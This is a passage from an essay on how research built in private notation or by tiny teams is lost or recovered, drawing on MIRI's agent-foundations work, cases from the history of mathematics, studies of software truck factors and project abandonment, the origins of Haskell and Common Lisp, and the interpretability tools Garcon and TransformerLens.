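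The organisers share MIRI's belief that pressure to produce presentable results pushes people away from the hardest questions. One participant recalls that halfway through the month, the organisers told everyone to stop because people were focusing far too much on output. But Soares had treated explanation as a distraction from forming new concepts, whereas the organisers think teaching forces people to rework their ideas. There were too few good mentors to teach everyone, so they built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to one another. According to their retrospective, *AFFINE*, most of the learning happened between participants.

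It is unclear how much of the older researchers' skill the seminar can pass on. Before it began, Johannes Mayer objected that studying existing theories can be a way to avoid the real work, which requires people to keep going when there is no obvious next step. He saw no plan for teaching that. Bagiński replied that the organisers would try to pass on such skills even if nobody could state them clearly, but he did not expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer later joined the seminar as a mentor.

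A month after the seminar, participants rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem 8.6 out of 10. The organisers put little weight on these scores, and they had not expected new research within the month. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January. It also hopes to run a longer fellowship, and eventually to support several research organisations.

### What remains of the research

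The table covers the main pieces of work by people who were at MIRI or had its support.

| Work | Main researchers | What outsiders can use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilizers | Taylor | A published paper |
| Logical induction | Garrabrant and colleagues | A published paper |
| Cartesian frames | Garrabrant | A series of posts that ends with suggestions for further work |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Kosoy and Appel | The original posts, later papers and Gelb's rewritten introduction |
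| Condensation | Eisenstat | A paper, Demski's explanations and an author who answers questions |
| Soares's solution to the original tiling problem | Soares | A sentence and a footnote that mention it |
| The private programme begun in 2017 | Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares | A general description |

Papers have kept some of this work in use long after its authors left MIRI. Taylor proposed quantilizers, agents that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best one. She left in 2017, but in the organisers' sketch of a typical day at the 2026 seminar, a participant asks about them. Sabien considers the agent foundations team a clear success because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. He is not a neutral judge, but outsiders can read those ideas and disagree with him, whereas they have no way to check his verdict on the failed research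 push.

Infra-Bayesianism and condensation have needed continued work by a few people as well as publication. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020, when hardly anyone could use it. It became usable because Kosoy and Appel kept working on it and helped people who wanted to explain it. Condensation still relies heavily on Eisenstat and Demski. If both had given up research in 2024, outsiders would probably have had a few talks and no paper.

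One result that may already be lost to outsiders concerns tiling, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve important properties, such as those that make it safe. Soares said in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." The highlights MIRI listed in 2020 included no such paper. In 2024 Demski still described tiling as his main research programme, though he was asking a broader question and may well have known what Soares had found.

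The private programme is harder to classify, because the three people whose ideas it came from were all still at MIRI in 2026. They could presumably still describe the theory if MIRI decided to release it, but they may be less able to reconstruct the details of the software, since some of the people who worked on it left in 2020. MIRI could also say which approaches it tried and where they got stuck, which might be safer to release than the theory. Turner worried in 2018 about unknowingly repeating MIRI's successes, but anyone who now looks for a transparent alternative to gradient descent could just as easily repeat three years of its failures.

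## Cases from the history of mathematics

MIRI gave up its private programme only six years ago, so it is too early to say what anyone has lost by it. Some older mathematics stayed in private notation, or in a few people's heads, for decades or centuries, and historians can often say who eventually understood it and how.

*How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2026) describes three social stages in the life of a notation. First, an inventor or small group develops it and tries it on various problems. Then it spreads, and new users adapt it or choose between it and its rivals. Software engineers, for example, had more than fifty modelling languages by the late 1980s, before an effort to unify them. In the last stage, committees, textbooks, exams and software fix one version, and changing it becomes slow and difficult. For example, SignWriting, a way of writing sign languages,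 originally showed each sign as an observer sees it. In 1984 two Deaf members of staff pointed out that signers see their own hands, and the switch to the signer's view took more than four years because ten years of books used the observer's view.

Feynman, who gave up his schoolboy trigonometry symbols, later invented diagrams that became standard in particle physics. He meant them only for his own calculations and left some rules unwritten, including the rule that exactly three lines meet at every junction. Freeman Dyson refined the theory and published it first. Two physicists in Japan, Koba and Takeda, devised similar diagrams around the same time, and Zhang and colleagues think Feynman's were adopted instead partly because of his fame and the influence of institutions like Princeton.

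Zhang and colleagues compared published histories of individual notations, starting with music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, and checked some of the original documents. They added cases until no new patterns appeared, ending with 33. One pattern relevant to small research groups is that close-knit users tend to simplify their symbols quickly, which may make the symbols harder for newcomers to learn. The method relies on interpretation rather than measurement. The researchers call the result an initial step and note that its stages overlap. Histories rarely describe the moment of invention, so they used laboratory studies to fill that gap. They looked only at well-established notations, which excludes any that disappeared with their inventors.

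### Thomas Harriot's papers

Thomas Harriot was probably the best English mathematician of his generation, but the only book he published was about Virginia, which he had visited on an expedition for Walter Raleigh. His later patron, the Earl of Northumberland, paid him whether he published or not. When Harriot died in 1621, he left thousands of sheets of notes on mathematics, optics and astronomy.

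Harriot wrote algebra almost without words. He used a for an unknown quantity, aa for its square and aaa for its cube, where his predecessor François Viète still wrote out "quadratum" and "cubus". He also built up equations by multiplying simple factors. In modern brackets,

(a − b)(a − c) = aa − ba − ca + bc.

The product is zero only if a equals b or c, so those are the solutions, and the right-hand side shows how they combine to give the coefficients. In one worked example Harriot found all four solutions of

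aaaa − 6aa + 136a = 1155.

They are 5, −7, 1 + √−32 and 1 − √−32. Many mathematicians of his time would have accepted only the first.

Harriot knew his notes would be hard to read. In his will he asked Nathaniel Torporley, a clergyman and mathematician, to separate the important papers from the waste and prepare them for publication. If Torporley could not understand "some manner of Notations", he was to ask Walter Warner or another of the earl's attendants, and after them two more of Harriot's friends. This gave Torporley at least four people who could help with the notation, and some alignment theories have fewer.

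In the end Warner edited the algebra, which was published in 1631 as *Artis Analyticae Praxis*. The book kept most of Harriot's notation but left out the negative and complex solutions, so by its standards the equation above has one solution. Torporley wrote an angry commentary on the editing. Warner had worked alongside Harriot for years and could probably read the material he dropped, so the case suggests that an interpreter can understand a private notation and still pass on only the parts he approves of.

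The rest of Harriot's papers fared worse. One treatise gave formulas for filling in the gaps in numerical tables, with almost no explanation. Several mathematicians saw or copied it over the following decades, but nobody published it. Isaac Newton and James Gregory independently found equivalent formulas about fifty years later. The astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach came across Harriot's papers in a country house in 1784. Oxford considered publishing an edition, but the mathematician who examined the papers advised against it. In 2003, Jacqueline Stedall reassembled the algebra from sheets that had long been out of order, and in 2009 she and Janet Beery published the treatise on tables.

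By then Harriot's papers mattered only to historians, and he had lost most of the credit for his work. René Descartes had published a similar theory of equations, including negative solutions, in 1637, so this delayed algebra only briefly. The table formulas took longer to become widely known, though the few people with copies could use them in the meantime.

### Newton's dots and Leibniz's d

Newton was nearly as reluctant to publish as Harriot. He worked out the essentials of calculus by 1666 and showed manuscripts to a few colleagues, but his main treatise on it, written in 1671, did not appear until 1736, nine years after his death. In 1676 he wrote to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz about his methods and put the central problem of calculus in code, by listing how often each letter occurred in a Latin sentence that stated it. The code would let Newton prove later that he had known the problem,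 without telling Leibniz anything useful.

Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton and published it in 1684 in his own notation. The brothers Jacob and Johann Bernoulli taught themselves from his papers, and in 1696 the Marquis de l'Hôpital published a textbook based on Johann's lessons. Newton adopted his dot notation only in the early 1690s, so Leibniz's notation was already spreading before Newton's was in print. Zhang and colleagues cite the two notations as an example of separate inventions that met the same need, followed by a "war" between notations.

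The table shows a simple derivative in both notations and then the chain rule, which applies when y depends on x through a third quantity, u. Newton's dots stand for rates of change over time.

| Problem | Newton | Leibniz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y = x³ | ẏ = 3x²ẋ, so ẏ/ẋ = 3x² | dy/dx = 3x² |
| y = u³, where u = x² + 1 | ẏ = 3u²u̇ and u̇ = 2xẋ, so ẏ/ẋ = 6xu² | dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx = 3u² × 2x = 6xu² |

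Both methods work, and neither is much longer. Leibniz's chain rule is easier to remember because it looks like cancelling a fraction, although the temptation to cancel bothered Feynman. Leibniz's notation also names the second variable, which matters more when something depends on two quantities. For example, the height of a vibrating string depends on both time and position along the string. From the 1740s, mathematicians on the Continent built much of their physics on equations that contain rates of change in both time and position.

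In 1812 a group of Cambridge students, including Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock, founded the Analytical Society to promote Continental mathematics, including Leibniz's d notation for calculus, which they preferred to the Newtonian dots used at the university. The society published one volume and faded as its members graduated, but the three translated a French textbook by Sylvestre Lacroix in 1816 and published a collection of worked examples in 1820. As an examiner, Peacock used d's in the university's 1817 mathematics exam, while his fellow examiner kept using dots. Within a few years the exam used Leibniz's notation, so students had to learn it.

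In his 1989 study of calculus in Britain, the historian Niccolò Guicciardini corrected the usual claim that loyalty to Newton's dots held British mathematics back for a century. In his account, the British differed from their Continental colleagues in the problems they worked on and the institutions that employed them, as well as in their notation. Brook Taylor and Colin Maclaurin did important work with dots in the first half of the eighteenth century. Reform had also begun well before 1812, at Scottish universities, military schools and Trinity College Dublin, and Robert Woodhouse of Cambridge had used Leibniz's notation in a book in 1803.

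The Scottish mathematician John Playfair had similarly complained in 1808 that a person who knew everything British authors had written on mathematics might still be stuck on the first page of Leonhard Euler. But he called the difference in notation "a difficulty easily overcome", and blamed the reader's ignorance of methods that Euler took for granted. Readers of infra-Bayesianism seem to have had the same experience, with the symbols as the smallest of their problems. Students who worked through Lacroix learned the methods and the d notation together, so the reform's success does not show how much the notation contributed by itself.

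### How William Thurston emptied one field and filled another

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston compared two of his experiences. The first was his work in the early 1970s on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, roughly as a book is made of pages. He published proofs of a series of major theorems, and within a few years people were leaving the subject. Colleagues told him, meaning it as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". Students heard that they should avoid foliations because Thurston was solving all the open problems, although he thought many interesting questions remained.

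Thurston blamed the way he had communicated. His papers drew on background knowledge that the young field had not yet standardised, and they recorded his conclusions without the thinking behind them. He would remark in passing that a certain quantity measured the "helical wobble" of a foliation, which mystified most readers. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand the subject and needed theorems of their own to prove to get any credit.

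Thurston behaved differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that any such space (with some technical conditions) can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. The proof combined several subjects, and few people knew them all. He wrote that the necessary infrastructure was in his head, not in the mathematical community. So he put much of his effort into lectures, workshops and students, and circulated notes from a course he taught at Princeton. He was slow to write up all the theorems he could prove, which left some for others, and the field flourished.

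Thurston's essay also gives rough figures for how much time shared background saves. Specialists in the same subfield can often explain a major new proof to each other in minutes, while presenting it to the whole subfield takes an hour's talk. The written paper runs to 15 or 20 pages, which specialists need hours or perhaps days to read. The reading effort b in Olah and Carter's formula can therefore vary enormously for the same proof, depending on who is reading and whether they can ask questions.

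Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used the same episode as a warning a year earlier. They complained that Thurston had never fully published his proof for that large class of spaces, and said the claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many researchers. Other mathematicians wrote out complete accounts over roughly two decades. Thurston's essay was partly a reply to Jaffe and Quinn, so it is a defence as well as a history. His conjecture about three-dimensional spaces also implied the Poincaré conjecture, which alone might have drawn people to the subject, and foliations had no such attraction. Still, his account suggests that a way of thinking can stay private even after correct proofs are published, and that people can learn it from someone who teaches it before the full proofs exist. It is less certain that a reader far from Princeton, with only the notes, learned as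 much.

### Michael Freedman's discs

Quinn knew about hard proofs from helping Michael Freedman rewrite one. In 1981 Freedman proved the disc embedding theorem, which concerns surfaces in four-dimensional spaces. Two sheets usually meet along a line in ordinary space, at separate points in four dimensions, and not at all in five or more. To pull surfaces apart in a high-dimensional space, topologists slide them across a disc, but in four dimensions the disc tends to cross itself.

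Andrew Casson had suggested removing each crossing with another disc. That disc will have crossings of its own, which need more discs, and so on without end. Freedman proved that the infinite tower is equivalent to an ordinary thickened disc if one allows any amount of stretching and crumpling. This let topologists do in many four-dimensional spaces what they could already do in higher dimensions. It also settled the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Freedman received a Fields Medal in 1986.

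A few specialists went through Freedman's argument with him in 1981 and were convinced, but most other topologists could not follow the 97-page paper. Its last part depended on delicate techniques for shrinking parts of a space, from a school of topology that younger mathematicians no longer studied. Freedman and Quinn published a book with a modified proof in 1990, but it was also very hard to read. Few people had the skill to see why the steps worked, and those who did were getting older. Nothing had been kept secret, and the notation was not especially strange.

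The theorem was still very useful because its statement used terms every topologist knew, so people could apply it without reading the proof. That is harder with a theory whose definitions are in dispute. But people could not easily extend the theorem. It requires a condition on the loops that cannot be shrunk to a point within a space, and nobody knows whether that condition is necessary. Anyone who wants to remove the condition has to understand the proof.

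In 2013 Freedman gave a series of lectures by video link to mathematicians at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn. Their notes grew into *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021), edited by Stefan Behrens, Boldizsár Kalmár, Min Hoon Kim, Mark Powell and Arunima Ray, with contributions from about twenty people. It follows the approach of the 1990 book, fills in missing arguments and has about five times as many pages as the original paper.

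The rescue came forty years after the proof, under unusually good conditions. Freedman was alive and willing to explain everything again, an institute could bring the readers together, and the theorem was important enough to justify years of their time. A less important result in the same state would probably not have attracted twenty authors.

### Shinichi Mochizuki's theory and the abc conjecture

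In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). He said they proved the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, and c is about 30 to the power 1.43. The conjecture is that for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product of its primes raised to that power.

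Hardly anyone could read the papers. In Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, Vesselin Dimitrov said he could follow many of the separate arguments but not the overall strategy, and called the notation "unprecedentedly indigestible". His colleague Kiran Kedlaya had once expected a consensus by about 2017, but the more he read, the later he expected it.

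Three months after Mochizuki's claimed proof appeared, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof counts only once it has convinced other mathematicians, and that the person claiming it is responsible for convincing them. Mochizuki thinks that people who want to understand IUT rigorously must study the papers in detail. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), he acknowledges a vicious circle, in which nobody will put in that effort unless they are confident the theory is correct, which they can't be until they have studied it. A mathematician made the same complaint about infra-Bayesianism, but Mochizuki is making it about a theory he invented.

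#### The disputed step

Mochizuki's summary makes the last step sound simple. The theory deals with a quantity h, the height of an elliptic curve, which roughly measures how complicated the numbers in the curve's equation are. IUT is supposed to show that h and N times h are equal apart from a small error, where N is a large number. If the error is at most C, then

Nh ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C/(N − 1).

This is an upper limit on the height, and limits of this kind lead to the abc conjecture. The argument works only if the h on the left and the h on the right are measured on the same scale. Mochizuki uses several copies of a number system, joined by links that preserve multiplication but not addition, and he needs to compare quantities from different copies.

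Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the theory with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They reported that the proof broke down at this comparison, which is Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. When they matched up the copies consistently, they found a conversion factor so large that it made the inequality useless. Mochizuki replied that their simplifications had turned his theory into a different one. A journal run by his institute published the papers in 2021.

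In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) takes a third position. He agrees there is a problem, because Mochizuki's definitions are too weak to prove that there are two or more distinct structures to compare. But he thinks Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that such structures cannot exist.

#### The attempt to check it by computer

Two groups are now trying to put the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Mochizuki's own group has a five-stage plan, and in April 2026 it was early in the first stage, the disputed corollary. He says the group has written code that records the logic of the final part, but that the code is still skeletal and not ready for public release. He adds that how well it works as an explanation still depends on how much the reader already understands about the theory. Until the group releases the code,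 it is one more private tool to outsiders, who can't see whether it proves the disputed comparison or assumes it.

The other group, Project LANA, includes mathematicians from Japan and abroad and began preparing in autumn 2023. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the group's interim report of July 2026. Many members still cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. In particular, the IUT papers do not clearly explain why two ways of calculating the same volume must agree. LANA has suspended judgment on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture, because the trouble could be a real gap or the members' lack of understanding. It has not yet put the disputed points into a form that Lean can check.

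In *Various and Sundry*, the mathematician Peter Woit (2026) reads the report as confirming a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had found one, and concludes that the journal's refereeing failed. Wolfgang Keller, commenting on the post, quoted passages from the report that complicate this reading. LANA agrees that Scholze and Stix's comparison fails, but does not think Mochizuki's argument needs it. In LANA's view, the argument depends entirely on a different compatibility condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which the group cannot prove. Woit, who calls his view a non-expert opinion, replied that this changes nothing because the needed argument is still missing.

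Fourteen years after the papers appeared, mathematicians still disagree about whether they contain a proof that needs explaining or only an attempted proof. But the disagreement has narrowed from 500 pages to a single condition. People narrowed it by restating the argument in order to formalise it, before Lean had checked the disputed part. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, a German magazine article, reports on mathematicians who are trying to stop the dispute from overshadowing anabelian geometry, an older field that IUT builds on.

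### Losses that left no record

Harriot, Newton, Thurston, Freedman and Mochizuki were all well known or had claimed famous results, and their papers survived. Historians can estimate how long Harriot's table formulas were delayed only because his notes still exist and other people later found the same formulas. They can't make such an estimate for a notation that an unknown mathematician used for twenty years and never explained.

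Famous cases can make the recovery of work left in private notation look much more common than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 mathematicians leave such work and other people eventually recover the work of ten. If historians write about eight of those ten and only two of the other 90, four out of five cases they describe will be recoveries, although the true rate is one in ten.

The bias may also run the other way, making the losses seem more harmful than they were. People spend years recovering a theory because they have reason to think it is valuable, as the Bonn group did with Freedman's proof. Most work that vanished was probably less important, and some of it was wrong, so its disappearance may have done little harm or even saved readers some time. Nobody can know how eighteenth-century mathematics would have developed if Newton had published in 1671, or how the study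 of foliations would have developed if a better expositor had presented Thurston's theorems. To find out how often private work survives its authors, someone would have to choose the projects before knowing how they turned out.

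## Software projects and interpretability tools after their authors leave

Software leaves a fuller record of abandoned work than mathematics does, because programmers' tools store every change to a program with its author's name, even if nobody later cares about the program. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur drew on software for his well-known argument, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), that written records are not enough.

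Naur thought that programmers mainly produce a theory of how their program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are by-products. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of something if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with the theory of a program know why each part is the way it is. When someone wants a new feature, they can see how it resembles something the program already does. Naur argued that no set of rules can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture how people recognise a face. He therefore called a program dead once its team had broken up, even if it still ran and produced useful results.

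His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A team wanted to extend a good compiler written by another team to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The new team received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design and the right to ask for advice. Yet in several major proposals, it ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives, so the new team got the compiler it wanted.

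The compiler deteriorated after other programmers took it over without access to the original team. About ten years later, one of the original programmers learned that its structure was still visible, but that disorganized additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documents alone. He recommended that a new team normally throw away the old code and solve the problem from scratch. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work alongside people who already have its theory, much as the laser builders in Collins's study needed contact with a working laboratory.

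Naur offered only two cases, which he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. But in the compiler case, the new team already had the relevant information in writing and failed to see where it applied, which suggests that writing more down may not be enough to rescue private work. Naur also considered the choice of notation secondary. If he was right, translating a departed theorist's symbols would recover what is on the page, but not the ability to tell which extensions fit the theory.

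(Programmers can now also run code whose theory nobody ever had. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) contrasts Naur's dispersed teams with maintainers who let AI tools make changes they don't understand.)

### Counting the people a project depends on

In 1994 a member of Python's mailing list posted an imaginary announcement that Guido van Rossum, the language's creator, had died. The member had just come from a meeting where people objected to using Python because it depended on one person. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) uses this story to introduce a measure of such dependence called the truck factor, which is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project without enough people who know its code.

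To estimate it, they first score how well each developer knows each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC).

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes they made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. The weights come from earlier research on other software. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score.

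Suppose Ann created a file and changed it five times, and Ben changed it ten times. Ann scores 4.44 and Ben 4.36, so both count as authors, and Ann ranks slightly higher although Ben made twice as many changes.

The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. If Ann is the only author of 40 files out of 100, Ben of 30 and two other people of 15 each, removing Ann leaves 60 files with an author and then removing Ben leaves 30, so the truck factor is 2.

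Avelino and Passos's team examined 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and another 31% had one of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57, even without its device drivers. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, which installs other software, scored 250 with its thousands of short installation recipes and 2 without them.

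The researchers also asked developers whether losing these people would put their projects in trouble. Of the 57 projects with a clear answer, 30 agreed at least partly and 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else could take over. Some developers objected to the emphasis on who created a file. One pointed out that "even the original author" has to approach old enough code with fresh eyes. When asked what would soften the loss of an important developer, developers mentioned documentation 36 times and an active community 15 times, so they trusted documents much more than Naur did.

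Small truck factors are also normal outside popular projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and uses a simpler measure, the number of people who together made half of the changes. After merging different names for the same person, the paper found that this number was 1 for 96.48% of projects. About 84% of the projects had only one developer, so many of them are probably exercises or personal tools that nobody else needs.

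By any such count, a typical alignment theory has a truck factor of 1 or 2. That makes it no more fragile than most software, but what happens to software when its key developers leave?

### How often somebody takes over

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects and looked for moments when every developer in the truck factor had left. They counted a project as surviving if it later gained at least one new truck-factor developer. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with many more projects.

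| | Popular projects (2019) | Wider selection (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Selection | Among the 500 with the most stars (users' bookmarks) in each of six groups of languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| Lost all their main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Survived, out of those | 41% | 27% |
| Recoveries that relied on one new main developer | 86% | 96% |

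Popularity may explain part of the difference between 16% and 90%, but the definitions seem to matter too. In the 2019 study, developers counted as gone only if someone else was still changing the project at least a year after their last contribution, so a project where everybody stopped at once did not count as abandoned. The researchers also excluded projects labelled as unmaintained. Nourry and colleagues counted developers as gone after a year without a contribution, so their 90% should include projects that stopped, perhaps because they were finished.

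Neither figure is a survival rate for software in general. Like the famous cases from mathematics, the 2019 sample favors survivors, since a project that died early was unlikely to rank among the most popular projects years later. The later study's wider sample is less affected by this bias, and its survival rate is lower. The findings also conflict on which projects survive. In the 2019 study, the survivors were younger and had fewer changes and developers than the other abandoned projects, but in the later study they were older and had more of both.

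Avelino and colleagues heard from 33 of the developers who had taken over. The most common motive, mentioned by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. Among those who answered a question about what had helped them, 41% mentioned friendly and active owners. The most frequent obstacle was lack of time, followed by lack of permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the person who could grant it had disappeared. Most of the rescues (64%) happened within a year of the loss.

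People can use a program for years without understanding its code, and some of them later have a reason to learn it. People have to understand a theory in private notation before they can use it, so hardly anyone depends on it when its author leaves. Freedman's disc theorem was an exception because topologists could apply the statement without reading the proof.

The 2019 study also seems to contradict Naur. In 41% of the surviving projects, all the new main developers made their first contribution after the old ones left. They may have asked the old developers or minor contributors for help, and Naur admitted that a completely dead program is rare. The surviving projects were also small, with a median of 54 files when they lost their main developers, whereas Naur was writing about large programs. Still, his claim that revival from documents is "strictly impossible" looks too strong, at least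 for small programs.

But these studies set a low standard for survival. The later programmers who spoiled the compiler's design would count as a success if they had changed enough of its files. None of the figures measures whether the new developers understood the old design, replaced it with a good one of their own or gradually obscured it with patches.

*Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examines how long recoveries lasted in 750 scientific software projects that an earlier survey had classified as abandoned after six months without changes, but that later showed new activity. Of these, 27.9% had a lasting recovery, with more than 100 further changes. Another 31.6% recovered and then declined, and 11.5% had only automatic updates or a brief burst of up to five changes. A new contributor took over in 48 projects, ten of which had a lasting recovery.

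The original contributors returned 2.7 times as often as new people took over, among projects where the students who classified them could tell who did the work after the pause. However, the students recorded a new contributor as the trigger for the revival more often than a returning maintainer. The sample favours visible projects, and in more than half of the cases the records did not show why work had stopped. The median pause before a lasting recovery was three months, so many of the returning contributors had probably never really left.

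### Losing part of a large team

Large companies rarely lose everyone who knows a program, but they lose some people every year. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby and colleagues (2016) examined the Chrome browser and a product of the telecommunications company Avaya. They counted a file as abandoned when people who had since left were the last to change at least 90% of its lines.

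The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files per quarter in this way, but the median was only 130 because a few quarters were much worse. The researchers extrapolated from only eight quarters of data that losses in the worst 5% of quarters would average 797 files. They also simulated random departures, which caused larger losses than the real ones, likely in part because people who have contributed a lot are less inclined to leave.

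According to Wilson (2021), who reviewed the study under the same title, most of the developers who took over abandoned files had at least a year's experience (81% at Avaya and 54% at Chrome). Newcomers in their first quarter took over only 16% of Chrome's abandoned files. Using the records, the researchers correctly predicted a file's successor 48% of the time for Avaya and 34% for Chrome.

Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, applied the method to eight open-source projects, including Chromium, which Chrome is built on. In seven of them, at least a quarter of the abandoned files were still present and still abandoned two years later, and in five, more than half were. Some of these files may have worked well enough to need no attention. The method also assumes that only the last person to change a line understands it, which ignores colleagues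 who reviewed the code.

These projects had hundreds or thousands of contributors, so someone with relevant experience usually remained. If only two people know a theory and one leaves, the other is the only possible successor and may already have their own research programme.

### How a dozen languages became Haskell

In the 1980s, groups of computer scientists kept inventing nearly identical programming languages. The languages were "lazy", meaning they calculate a value only when something needs it, so a program can define an infinite list and use just the first ten items. Researchers had invented lazy evaluation three times independently, and by 1987 there were more than a dozen lazy languages.

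According to *A History of Haskell* (Hudak, Hughes and colleagues, 2007), almost all of the lazy functional languages that preceded Haskell were used at only one site. The exception was David Turner's Miranda, which ran at 120 sites. None of the other groups had enough people to design a language, build good software for it and attract users. In each paper, researchers had to describe their own language before explaining what they had done with it. They came to feel that the languages were "all roughly the same, bar the syntax".

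Haskell's designers met at a conference in Portland, Oregon, in September 1987 and decided to create a common language. They wanted to start from Miranda, but its creator, Turner, refused. They wanted anyone to be free to extend and distribute the new language, while Turner wanted every Miranda program to run unchanged everywhere and asked them to make their language clearly different from his. So they designed Haskell from scratch and published its first definition in April 1990. They had meant to include only well-tried ideas, but they added type classes, a new way for one operation, such as testing equality, to work on many kinds of data. They doubt that they would have developed type classes if Turner had agreed.

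The years of separate work were useful. A Swedish group, for instance, worked out how to compile lazy programs into fairly efficient machine code, and everyone could learn from that. The groups explored separately and then combined what they knew, like the pairs in Derex and Boyd's virtual remedy experiment. This account comes from four committee members, who had reason to judge the result favorably.

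Haskell's designers also had an easier task than alignment theorists would. The existing languages had similar expressive power and the same mathematical basis, so choosing one meant giving up little except familiar habits. Wentworth's natural latents and Eisenstat's condensation differ in what they can describe, so a committee could not merge them by agreeing on symbols. A common language also does not make work public by itself, since MIRI later wrote much of its unreleased code in Haskell.

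### Lisp and its private dialects

Lisp, which dates from the late 1950s, makes it unusually easy to build a private language. Its programs have the same form as its data, so a programmer can add new constructions to the language by writing macros, which are short programs that rewrite other programs. A colleague who opens the code later has to learn those constructions before they can understand it.

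In a 2011 essay, "The Lisp Curse", Rudolf Winestock blamed Lisp's lack of success on the language's power. In most languages, a large feature takes a team, which has to agree on a design and document it. A good Lisp programmer can build the feature alone, to suit one person's needs, and has little reason to cooperate with others who are doing the same. The essay is an opinion piece with no data comparing projects, and Lisp's history only partly supports it.

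By 1981 Maclisp, a Lisp dialect from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had several incompatible descendants. The US military's research agency, which paid for much of the work, worried about the incompatibility, and the groups developing them began designing Common Lisp. Guy Steele published a description in 1984, and a committee turned it into an American national standard ten years later. The standard included a system for object-oriented programming that combined ideas from rival systems. So Lisp programmers did cooperate on the kind of large feature that Winestock says each of them would build alone.

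Scheme, another Lisp dialect, stayed separate, but Hudak and colleagues mention that its users already had a standard by the mid-1980s, when the designers of lazy languages did not. This suggests that ease of invention was not what kept programmers from agreeing on a shared language, since new dialects are especially easy to invent in Lisp.

Part of Winestock's argument still holds. Agreement on Common Lisp took about 13 years and began under pressure from a funder. Nobody has issued a revised standard since 1994, and programmers get some commonly used features, such as running several tasks at once, from separate libraries. A standard also doesn't prevent anyone from writing private macros on top of it. The Haskell committee had no comparable funder, but its members were tired of explaining their languages to one another. Small alignment groups may feel less of that pressure, because few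 outsiders try to build on their work.

### From Garcon to TransformerLens

The nearest case in alignment research is Garcon, a software tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *Garcon* (December 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the tool as a core part of the infrastructure for this research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Researchers there could use it to inspect and alter the inner workings of large language models. Outsiders could read the description, but Anthropic did not release the tool.

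Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Research Debt*. After leaving in 2022, Nanda tried to do independent research and became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he explains in the documentation for TransformerLens, the library he then wrote. There was excellent free software for training and running models, but very little for studying their internals. He also wanted to make his own research easier and more fun by minimizing the time between having an idea and seeing the result.

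TransformerLens works with models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. As the model processes a text, a researcher can record any of its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates, and can change or remove some of them to see how the output changes. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between words, and the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows how to display which words each head in the first layer draws on. The display software builds on PySvelte, which Anthropic had made public.

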